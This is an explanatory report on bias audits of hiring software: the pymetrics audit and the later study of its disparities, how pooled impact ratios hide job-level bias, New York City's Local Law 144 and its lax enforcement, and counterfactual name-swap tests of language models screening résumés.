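For the third question, the auditors imagined a client that wanted pymetrics' approval for a biased hiring process. Such a client might supply data only from white men, or have one employee play the games 50 times and pass the results off as those of 50 people. The auditors fed the software made-up data of this kind. Sometimes the software could not find a compliant model and stopped, and in other cases it produced a model that met the four-fifths rule despite the skewed data.

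The fourth answer depends more on people than on software, because the code did not prevent a data scientist from uploading a model without running the bias test. pymetrics instead required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

The fifth question concerned missing data. Players sometimes skip a game or lose their connection, and pymetrics filled each gap with the median value for all players. Black players had more gaps than any other group, so more of their results were filled in this way. The auditors compared this method with six others and found that it was the worst at reproducing real data. They then recalculated the impact ratios of one client's model with each method, and the model passed every time at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile. An employer that interviewed only the top tenth of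 applicants would have used a cut-off above the range in which the model reliably passed.

### What the audit did not cover

Wilson and colleagues were careful to list what they had not examined. Some of it they had agreed with pymetrics beforehand not to question:

- the choice of the four-fifths rule as the standard of fairness, and of the impact ratio as the measure
- the choice of groups, which left out combinations such as Black women
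- the decision to test models for bias after training them, rather than correct for bias during training

They also did not investigate whether the games measure what pymetrics says they measure, or whether those traits matter for doing a job well. They said that, as computer scientists, they were not qualified to judge. pymetrics showed them a confidential presentation on the subject, and they urged the company to publish the results. The audit also did not cover models that pymetrics customised for particular clients, some of whom had the company test different groups or replace the four-fifths rule.

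The auditors could not directly check whether the bias set resembled real applicants, one of the gaps that matter most for what came later. They did look at some indirect evidence. pymetrics had drawn its players from 191 countries, its models covered 16 of the 23 major groups in a standard US list of occupations, and an internal study had found that people of different races were about equally likely to disclose their race. The auditors found this somewhat reassuring but not conclusive.

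The auditors were more reassured by pymetrics' statement that it retested models after release, on the people who had applied, and replaced any that failed. This is a sensible way to catch a model that works on past players but not on new applicants. But the retesting was outside the scope of the audit, so the auditors had not checked the main protection against an unrepresentative bias set.

pymetrics had planned from the start to give the audit report to its clients. Its white paper for buyers, pymetrics' *Removing Bias from Talent Decisions with Artificial Intelligence*, lists "audited algorithms" among the things to look for in a vendor. It then says that pymetrics complies with the four-fifths rule "for all gender and ethnic groups" and that Northeastern had audited its platform for fairness. It does not mention any of the exclusions. A buyer could easily have concluded that the auditors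 had tested outcomes for applicants, when they had mainly tested a procedure.

### What happened to real applicants

The 2026 study covers 3.4 million people who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Just over half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion. pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information before publication but not change or block the findings. The Northeastern audit falls in the middle of this period, and Bommasani and colleagues do not separate models built before the audit from those built after.

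A position counted as having adverse impact if it failed the four-fifths rule for a racial group and the gap was statistically significant. The analysis covered only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled rate ÷ white rate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
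| Positions assessed | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact, before correction | 75 (8.5%) | 136 (17.6%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Adverse impact, after correction | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to the positions in the previous row | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Every group passes comfortably when all positions are pooled. pymetrics' own researchers had published this kind of analysis and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law. The results for Black and Asian applicants are much worse when each job is analyzed separately.

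The correction deals with a side effect of running hundreds of tests. Even if every model treated all groups alike, some positions would show a significant gap by chance. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the results of m tests from the smallest p-value to the largest. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if chance alone were at work.) It then finds the largest k for which

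kth smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 × k ÷ m

and accepts the first k results as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5% or less. For a picture of pymetrics as a whole, the corrected figures are the safer ones. But an employer or a regulator looking at a single job runs a single test, and for them the uncorrected standard may be more relevant, as the researchers themselves point out.

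If the models had recommended Black applicants to the 82 positions as often as the most selected racial group, another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications from Black applicants would have gone through, an average gap of 29 percentage points. The average gap for Asian applicants was smaller, at 25 points, but the shortfall was larger, at 29,320 applications, because many more of them applied.

Some accounts of the study misreport its figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions where the system discriminated against their group. In the study, 26% of applications from Black applicants went to such positions, and 31% of Black applicants sent at least one. Most of these people were not rejected because of the disparity. The shortfall it caused is 7.5% of all applications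 from Black applicants.

pymetrics did much better on sex. Only 17 positions, or 1.8% of those assessed, had adverse impact against women, and they drew 0.6% of women's applications. The combinations of race and sex that the 2020 audit left out look worse. Some 44% of applications from Black women, and 35% of those from Black men, went to positions with adverse impact against them. These figures are not directly comparable with the 26% for all Black applicants, since the comparison is now with the most selected of a larger number of smaller groups. They do suggest that the decision to leave such groups out of the audit mattered.

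### How pooling hides a disparity

Two opposite disparities can cancel out completely. Suppose an employer uses pymetrics to fill warehouse and finance jobs, and 500 Black and 500 white people apply for each type of job.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Finance | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 0.71 |
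| Pooled | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, against white applicants in the warehouse and Black applicants in finance, but the pooled selection rates are equal. The warehouse model's higher selection rate for Black applicants does not help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

Exact mirror images were probably rare in pymetrics' data, since only four positions had adverse impact against white applicants after correction. But pooling can also hide a disparity by diluting it. If a model recommends 35% of Black and 50% of white applicants for one job, the impact ratio is 0.70. If the model for a second job of the same size recommends 50% of each group, the pooled ratio rises to 0.85, and the employer passes even though neither model favours Black applicants.

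Grouping the jobs into broad occupations can still hide adverse impact in individual positions. Among computer and mathematical jobs, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 15 of the 48 positions had adverse impact before correction and 8 after it. Architecture and engineering, with about ten positions, was the only occupation whose overall ratio fell below 0.8.

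Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling is based on a misreading of the federal guidelines, which were written to catch discrimination by a single employer and apply to each job separately. pymetrics seems to have known this. In a 2019 manual quoted in the audit report, the company told staff to calculate impact ratios separately for each combination of position and location. Bommasani and colleagues used a similar method. Pooled results have remained common in published audits, partly because New York City's bias audit law allows them.

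### Why a model can pass on the bias set and fail in use

A selection rate depends on the applicants as well as the model. Suppose a model recommends 70% of cautious players and 30% of the rest. In the bias set, half of group A and half of group B are cautious, so the model recommends 50% of each and has an impact ratio of 1. At one employer, however, 60% of applicants from group A are cautious, but only 25% of those from group B are. The same model now recommends 54% of group A and 40% of group B, so the impact ratio falls to 0.74 even though there was no mistake in the test.

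Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, make the general point. A model cannot pass the four-fifths rule in itself, only on a particular set of data. One that passes in New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. Equal numbers from each race, as in pymetrics' bias set, do not help if the people differ from real applicants in other ways, such as education or work history. (Raghavan also co-wrote the survey of hiring vendors' websites described earlier.)

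This problem was more likely because pymetrics reused models across positions. The 1,746 positions shared 555 models, an average of about three positions per model, and 42 models served more than one employer. Each position could attract a different mix of applicants, but the pre-release test gave one result per model.

Another possible cause is luck. pymetrics' software used the same bias set to search for a model and to approve the one it chose. Among many candidates, some will look fairer on that set than they really are, and the search will tend to pick them. But with 10,000 players split evenly among five racial groups, or about 2,000 in each, the margin of error on an impact ratio is only about 0.06 at a pass rate of 50%. Luck could let a model with a true ratio of 0.77 pass the bias check, but it could hardly explain average gaps of 25 to 29 points. Differences between past players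 and real applicants are a more plausible explanation, although neither study tested this directly.

Retesting on real applicants should have caught many of these cases. Bommasani and colleagues did not examine how well the retesting worked, and pymetrics may have replaced some of the models they flagged. But by then the models had already screened the people in the data. A job that draws most of its applications in one hiring round may be filled before there are enough results to test.

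### The four-fifths rule as a training target

pymetrics' white paper told buyers that US law defined fair hiring by the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim reply that it was only ever a rule of thumb for federal agencies, and that courts have generally declined to treat it as decisive.

Their main concern is how developers now use the four-fifths rule. An investigator applies it after the fact, as a rough sign that something may be wrong. A developer who builds it into training instead tells the software to find the most accurate model whose impact ratio is at least 0.8 on the given data. The resulting model can meet that condition whether or not it removes the cause of the disparity. The software may drop a feature that reflects past discrimination, or one that is useful for the job and happens to differ between groups. Psychologists who design tests by hand have long weighed such choices,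 but an automated search makes them with no stated reason.

An impact ratio does not measure job performance, so a program that recommended applicants by flipping a coin would score close to 1 for every group. Under the federal guidelines that the EEOC has now voted to rescind, agencies did not require an employer to show that a test predicted job performance unless the test had adverse impact. A vendor that trained its model to pass the four-fifths rule could therefore help its clients avoid having to show this. That makes it more important that the 2020 audit did not address whether the games predicted job performance, because the result that satisfied the auditors would also have spared an employer from having to prove it.

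A target also gives vendors a reason to choose test data that helps them meet it. Suppose a model recommends 50 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B, for a ratio of 0.6. The vendor could add 50 people from group B who closely match the client's staff. If 45 of them pass, group B's rate rises to 75 of 150, or 50%, and the ratio becomes 1, though the model would treat real applicants the same as before. There is no sign that pymetrics did this, and the auditors reported that it drew its bias sets more or less at random from a pool of over 600,000 people. But a buyer who sees only the final ratio cannot tell whether the vendor sampled at random or picked people to raise it. A regulator could not easily supply standard test data, because pymetrics' models use records of its own games and another vendor's might use video interviews.

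Raghavan and Kim would keep comparisons of selection rates, which, unlike measures of accuracy, do not rely on supervisors' ratings or other records that may be biased. The comparisons can also push a developer to look for a less discriminatory alternative, and recent research suggests that models with similar accuracy often differ a good deal in their effects on groups. Raghavan and Kim would add three tests before release: how well the model predicts the outcome, whether it predicts equally well for each group, and whether its scores are calibrated across groups. They also argue that passing an audit should never protect a firm from a later claim, because such protection would increase the incentive to manipulate the test.

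These extra tests would be hard to run for a company like pymetrics. A typical model's in group has 50 to 100 employees. If a tenth of them are Black, an auditor would have to judge the model's accuracy for Black employees from five to ten people. Some employers also refuse to reveal the race of their staff. Reliable results would probably require data from many clients with similar jobs, or several years of records on the people those clients hired.

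### The limits of the 2026 study and the company's response

About 60% of the applicants in the data had no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that the missing data led them to understate the problem, since they could not assess positions where too few applicants reported their race or count affected applicants who did not report theirs. The totals are understated, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction if applicants who reported their race scored differently from those who did not.

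The study also applies a US standard to a global group of applicants. Only 16% gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave no country. US law would not cover many of these jobs, and the racial categories may mean little to an applicant in India.

The study also cannot establish that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance, so they could not determine whether the models picked good employees or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. They did not know whom the employers hired. Some clients also sorted applicants into finer categories than "recommended" and "not recommended". Pymetrics is one vendor with an unusual product, so its results may not apply to software that screens résumés.

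*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. Harver can still show buyers an audit. *Understanding Your Assessment*, a pymetrics summary on the website of the bank Standard Chartered, says that BABL AI carries out an independent bias audit every year to comply with New York City's law, and that this "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant".

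Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the 2026 study, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that the amount of bias had surprised her. She had expected the vendor's algorithms to be an example of best practice because of its published audits, and said that buyers tend to take such findings "at face value". Unlike most vendors, pymetrics let one group of researchers read its code and gave another the data that exposed the problem. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage others from sharing data, and suggest that lawmakers consider making access compulsory.

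### Repeated rejection by one vendor's models

Impact ratios compare groups within a job, so they cannot show whether the same individuals keep failing at one employer after another. This could happen with pymetrics, because the company stored each person's results and reused them for up to 330 days. A bad session could count against someone in every application that used pymetrics during that period. If two employers shared a model, the applicant received the same score from both.

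If four employers each rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, about 3% of people who applied to all four would be rejected every time. Among pymetrics applicants who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. Bommasani and colleagues still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce after accounting for some positions being stricter than others. They ran the same analysis on an earlier experiment in which economists sent some 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of repeated rejection in that experiment was about what independent decisions would produce.

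Some of these people may have been poor candidates for all the jobs they chose, and the researchers had no way to check, so the excess does not prove that the models were unfair to them. The problem also affected few people in this data, because 84% of applicants applied to only one pymetrics position. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, and the software rejected about 20 of them (4%) every time.

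The effect would grow if more employers bought from the same vendor. To estimate how many applications a person would then need, the researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. But when the researchers limited each person to jobs related to the ones they had applied for, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

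## New York City's bias audit law for hiring software

pymetrics chose to have its models audited. An employer in New York City that screens applicants with such software has no choice: an outside auditor must have tested the software within the past year, and the employer must publish the results. The City Council passed this requirement, Local Law 144, in November 2021, and the city began to enforce it in July 2023. According to Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, it was the first law in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms.

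New York City's law requires an auditor to calculate the software's impact ratios by race and sex, and the employer to post them. However low the ratios are, the law does not bar the employer from using the software. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 headline that greatly overstated the requirement, saying companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

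### Which tools and employers the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) contains the law, the final rules and the official guidance. The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output about a person, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, which under the rules happens in three situations:

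- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, for example by a recruiter.

Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses the software as well as on what the software does. Suppose two firms buy the same résumé scorer. One gives the score 40% of the weight, and work history and a written test 30% each. The other weights all three equally. Only the first clearly needs an audit. Wright and colleagues point out that an applicant could encounter the same product at two employers and be protected by an audit at only one. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders cannot easily check.

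The law covers jobs based at least part of the time in a New York City office, remote jobs attached to one, and employment agencies located in the city. It applies to screening at any stage of hiring or promotion, but only of people who have applied for a specific position or are up for promotion. A recruiter who uses software to search a résumé database and decide whom to invite to apply does not need an audit.

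Auditors have to compare the sexes, the racial and ethnic groups that US employers report to the EEOC, and combinations such as Hispanic women. They don't have to look at age, disability or pregnancy, though job applicants have long faced discrimination on all three grounds. Groves and colleagues studied the public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying had helped keep the scope this narrow, according to Gerchick and colleagues.

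### Who counts as independent

Under the rules, an auditor is not independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, if it has an employment relationship with the vendor or with an employer that uses the tool, or if it has a financial interest in either. The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

An ordinary audit fee does not seem to count as a financial interest, because the city's guidance expressly allows a vendor to have an independent auditor test its product. The researchers who audited pymetrics in 2020 negotiated advance payment and the right to publish bad results. Local Law 144 requires neither, so a vendor can hold back part of the fee until it has seen the findings.

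### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The city's rules cite the federal guidelines that the EEOC has voted to rescind, but also state the formula themselves, so auditors can keep using it.

The rules include a made-up example in which a vendor's tool screens résumés for several employers. These are some of its results for combinations of race and sex:

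| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

In the example, only the ratio for Native American women is below 0.8, and it is so unstable that one more successful applicant would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let auditors omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these 17 women make up 0.7%. Auditors must still justify the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could work out the ratio. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits frequently gave no ratio for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. Excluding tiny samples is reasonable in a single audit, but if every auditor does it every year,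 nobody learns how these applicants fare.

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to decide what to do with it. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates

Scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median ÷ all people in the group

and then divides each group's scoring rate by the highest one. In the city's example, a tool rates 168 applicants for "culture fit". Of the Hispanic applicants, 64.2% score above the median, compared with 37.5% of the white applicants, which gives white applicants an impact ratio of 0.58. The lowest ratio in the example is 0.33, for Asian women. An employer with these results could post them and go on using the tool.

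The median is convenient because it works for any scale of scores, but few employers interview exactly half of their applicants. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply, and 500 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio in the audit is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 150 of them come from group A, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, and the impact ratio is 0.33. pymetrics checked its models at two cut-offs, which is more than New York requires. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores.

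### Which data the auditor may use

Auditors should normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real applicants, which can come from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool before. The rules don't set a minimum amount of data that an employer must contribute, and the employers in the pool need not have hired for the same kind of job. So a hospital could post an audit based almost entirely on applicants to shops and banks. The later study of pymetrics found that pooled figures can hide severe disparities in individual jobs.

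If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which the rules define only as any data that is not historical. The city lets the auditor decide what "statistically significant" means. It has also set no requirements for the test data, to "allow for flexibility", but the published summary must explain where the data came from. An employer that doesn't ask applicants about their race can also use an audit based on test data. It is not allowed to guess their race from their names or have software do so.

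Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of audit reports used test data and 75% used historical data. They could not tell which kind the other 9% used. Some of the test data was worthless for detecting bias. In at least one case, the auditor used a random-number function in Python to generate scores for imaginary applicants. Random scores will put about half of every large group above the median, whatever the real tool does. With 1,000 imaginary people in each of two groups, the impact ratio will nearly always be above 0.9. In another case, the test data gave every group an identical selection rate.

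### What the employer has to publish

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the bias audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants of unknown race or sex, and the size, rate and impact ratio of each group. The employer must also give the date it started using the tool. It can meet these requirements by posting a clearly labelled link to another website that has the information.

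An employer must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that software will assess them, but a general notice on its website is enough. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, though the employer may refuse the request unless another law requires one.

According to the city's guidance, Local Law 144 "does not require any specific actions based on the results" of a bias audit. Discrimination remains illegal under other laws, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces Local Law 144, passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites applicants to report only a missing audit, summary or notice.

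An employer can comply fully with Local Law 144 while posting an impact ratio of 0.3, but it breaks the law if it forgets to post its ratios, even perfect ones. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An audit under this law at most helps an employer comply with Local Law 144, so it cannot support pymetrics' statement that its annual audit "ensures" its tools are legally compliant.

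### What 116 published audits contained

The city keeps no central collection of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for them on company websites. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and position. Some employers and auditors had posted new reports at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results.

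In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by combinations of race and sex, not from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The other sets followed no clear pattern.

The 53% figure is evidence that employers do publish unfavorable numbers, at least for some groups, but it does not show that half of the tools discriminate. A full audit contains 23 impact ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations. Wright and colleagues had earlier collected 386 ratios from 13 reports, and 96% of them were above 0.8. If each ratio had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, 61% of full audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios will also come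 from groups as small as the 17 women in the city's example.

The choice of comparison group can also change the result. The city's definition has the auditor divide by the highest rate, so no ratio can be above 1. In 54% of the audits at least one ratio was above 1, so the auditors must have divided by a lower rate. Most of these were DCI Consulting Group's audits of tools from HireVue, a vendor of hiring assessments, and DCI's reports describe a method of combining data that sometimes had this effect. A lower comparison rate makes every other group look better. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 42%, the third group's impact ratio is 0.70 compared with the first group but 0.84 compared with the second.

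Basic information was also often missing. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use in 86% of the audits, although the law requires it. In 62%, they could not tell which jobs the tool had screened people for, though the law does not require that information. Without version numbers, they also could not tell whether a change in results from one year to the next reflected a change in the software.

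Some vendors and auditors drew sweeping conclusions from bias audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the published audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Warden AI's dashboard for the vendor Beamery marked every result green, meaning "clear", using only test data. BABL AI reported that Eightfold's matching software had "passed" its criteria, although the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool in any respect, though the firm prepares its clients before their audits.

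### How missing data could change the results

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In several, the applicants left out for this reason far outnumbered those included. Auditors have to report how many applicants they left out but can otherwise ignore them.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing people could make. Suppose that a tool assessed x people of unknown race. If all of them belonged to one group and the tool rejected every one, that group's selection rate would be as low as it could be. If they all belonged to the group and the tool selected every one, it would be as high as it could be:

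selected ÷ (known + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (known + x)

Here "known" is the number of applicants recorded as belonging to the group, and "selected" is the number of those the tool selected. Dividing both ends of the range by the highest selection rate of any group gives the range of possible impact ratios.

For example, suppose a tool selects 90 of 200 applicants known to be in group B, or 45%, while the most selected group has a rate of 50%. The audit would report an impact ratio of 0.90. But suppose the tool also assessed 100 people of unknown race, all of whom could belong to group B. If none of them were selected, group B's true selection rate would be 90 ÷ 300, or 30%, and its impact ratio would be 0.60. If all of them were selected, the rate would be 190 ÷ 300, or 63%, and the ratio would be 1.27, making group B the most selected. The published figure of 0.90 is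 therefore compatible with either serious adverse impact against group B or a clear advantage for it.

Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that both extremes are very unlikely, because people of every race leave the question blank. They therefore also tried assuming that the missing applicants have the same racial mix as the known ones. If group B makes up 40% of the known applicants in the example, 40 of the 100 missing applicants would belong to it, and the range would shrink to between 0.75 and 1.08. That range still covers the possibility that the tool rejected or selected all 40.

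In the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on the first assumption and 28% on the second. The truth is probably in between. After reviewing the literature, the researchers concluded that people who withhold their race are unlikely to have exactly the same racial mix as those who disclose it. These percentages show how many results are uncertain, not how many tools fail the four-fifths rule.

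Employers could remove much of the uncertainty with a number they already have. They may not know the race of the 100 missing people, but they know how many of them the tool selected. Suppose it was 45. The worst case for group B is now that all 55 rejected people belong to it and none of the 45 selected do. This table compares the ranges, keeping the most selected group's rate at 50% throughout:

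| What the auditor assumes or knows about the 100 people | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| 40 of them belong to group B | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| The tool selected 45 of them | 0.71 | 1.10 |

Local Law 144 does not require employers to publish this number. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require it and that auditors report a range alongside each impact ratio.

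### Vendors buy the audits and employers post them

The law places duties on employers but not on vendors. Wright and colleagues explain that a city can regulate employers within its borders but has little power over software companies based elsewhere. But employers usually rent their hiring software and have no access to its code or training data, so their simplest option is to ask the vendor for an audit. In the city's own example, employers do this, and the vendor collects records from several customers and gives them to an independent auditor.

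The law gave vendors a strong reason to commission audits, since customers cannot lawfully use a covered tool in New York City without one. One audit can serve many customers, each of which only has to post a link to it. Of the 13 reports that Gerchick and colleagues could track from 2023 to 2024, eight appear under a vendor's name alone, such as ADP or Eightfold. The other five concern a particular employer's use of a product, such as Morgan Stanley's use of Eightfold.

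Even an employer's own report may contain little about that employer. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits posted by different companies, which they called silent duplicates. Reports on HireVue tools from the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington appeared to draw on the same underlying analyses. DCI carried out all of the duplicated audits. The employers' data had plausibly been pooled, which the rules allow, but the reports did not make clear when or why they shared results. A JetBlue applicant could easily assume the figures on its website describe JetBlue's applicants.

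Three of the 11 auditors produced more than half of the reports. Holistic AI and DCI each produced 20%, and BABL AI produced 16%. One firm's choices, such as DCI's comparison groups, therefore affect a large share of the published results, although some concentration is natural in a new market and a firm that audits many tools can build expertise. Gerchick and colleagues also warn of "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for an auditor that will give it a good result. There is little sign of this in the reports they could follow, where only the vendor Covey is known to have changed auditors, but a company could still choose a lenient firm at the start and stay with it.

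Auditors have also criticized the law. In interviews with Groves and colleagues, summarized by Gerchick and colleagues, they said they had serious difficulty getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law leaves so much open to interpretation that bad actors could pick favorable data or technically comply while defeating its purpose. Some auditors have said publicly that a Local Law 144 audit is not a complete evaluation of a hiring tool, and some of the firms that vendors often hire have proposed changes to the requirements. Auditors who want to do thorough work have an interest in stricter rules, because an auditor that does more than the minimum risks losing clients to one that does not.

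### How few employers published anything

Wright and colleagues ran the first large compliance check about five months after enforcement began. They had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). A year later, Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

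These figures do not establish that most employers broke the law. An employer for which the students found no report might not use such software, might have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or might have put the report somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others were required to.

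They also describe a reason for employers not to publish audit results. A poor impact ratio on a public website could help a rejected applicant sue, and no federal agency had promised to protect employers that published one. Fines for a tool used every day would come to at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more. An employer with bad results might therefore give the software slightly less weight and conclude that the law no longer applies. If many did so, the published results would look better than those of the market as a whole.

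### Enforcement up to 2026

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has mostly relied on complaints to enforce the law, and it has received few. Applicants seldom know that software has scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. DCWP's commissioner told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

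In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Nobody had fully investigated these, but they included basic matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. The Comptroller's staff also tested the city's telephone hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached DCWP. One caller was advised to complain to the employer.

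According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints, closer review of audits and more help from the city's technology office. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI, would gain business from stricter enforcement, advised employers to prepare for it.

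The city has since given the agency a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who directed consumer protection at the FTC during the Biden administration, when the FTC brought its case against IntelliVision. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described Levine's AI strategy as stressing enforcement of existing laws. Much of the activity WilmerHale describes concerns prices and subscriptions, but the firm also advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

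Changes to the law itself have been slower. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but does not amend the audit requirement. In May, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an office of AI oversight within DCWP. The office would take complaints about AI in hiring, housing and credit, and could recommend enforcement, according to Hoodline (2026). Rejected applicants would have a clearer place to complain, but they would still need a way to find out that software had assessed them.

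## Language models that screen résumés: tests that change only the name

New York City's audits compare groups of real applicants, whose race is often missing from the records and whose qualifications may differ. A counterfactual test avoids both problems by changing only a demographic cue, such as the name on a résumé, and comparing the outputs. The testers choose the names, so no demographic data is missing, and both versions of a résumé list the same qualifications.

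The method suits large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because an employer can ask one to judge a résumé without training it for the task. Researchers have run millions of these comparisons since 2024 and found that some models favoured white applicants and men, many later ones favoured Black applicants and women, and some recent ones showed no detectable preference.

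### From fictitious applicants to language models

Economists developed the test to study human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). The later experiment with about 83,000 applications, which Bommasani and colleagues used as a comparison for pymetrics, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points between similar jobs at the same employer.

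Gao and colleagues repeated this design with a language model in place of the employer:

1. They collected about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs.
2. For each advertisement they created four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex.
3. They gave one candidate in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.
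4. They told the model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one candidate at a time, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

They did this with 14 models and 24,024 pairs per model, then ran a similar test for sex on 13 of them.

### Measuring the effect of a name

A pair affects the measured gap only if its two candidates get different answers. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate gets a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and n the number of all pairs, then

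Gap = (b − c) ÷ n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap was therefore 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an imbalance:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

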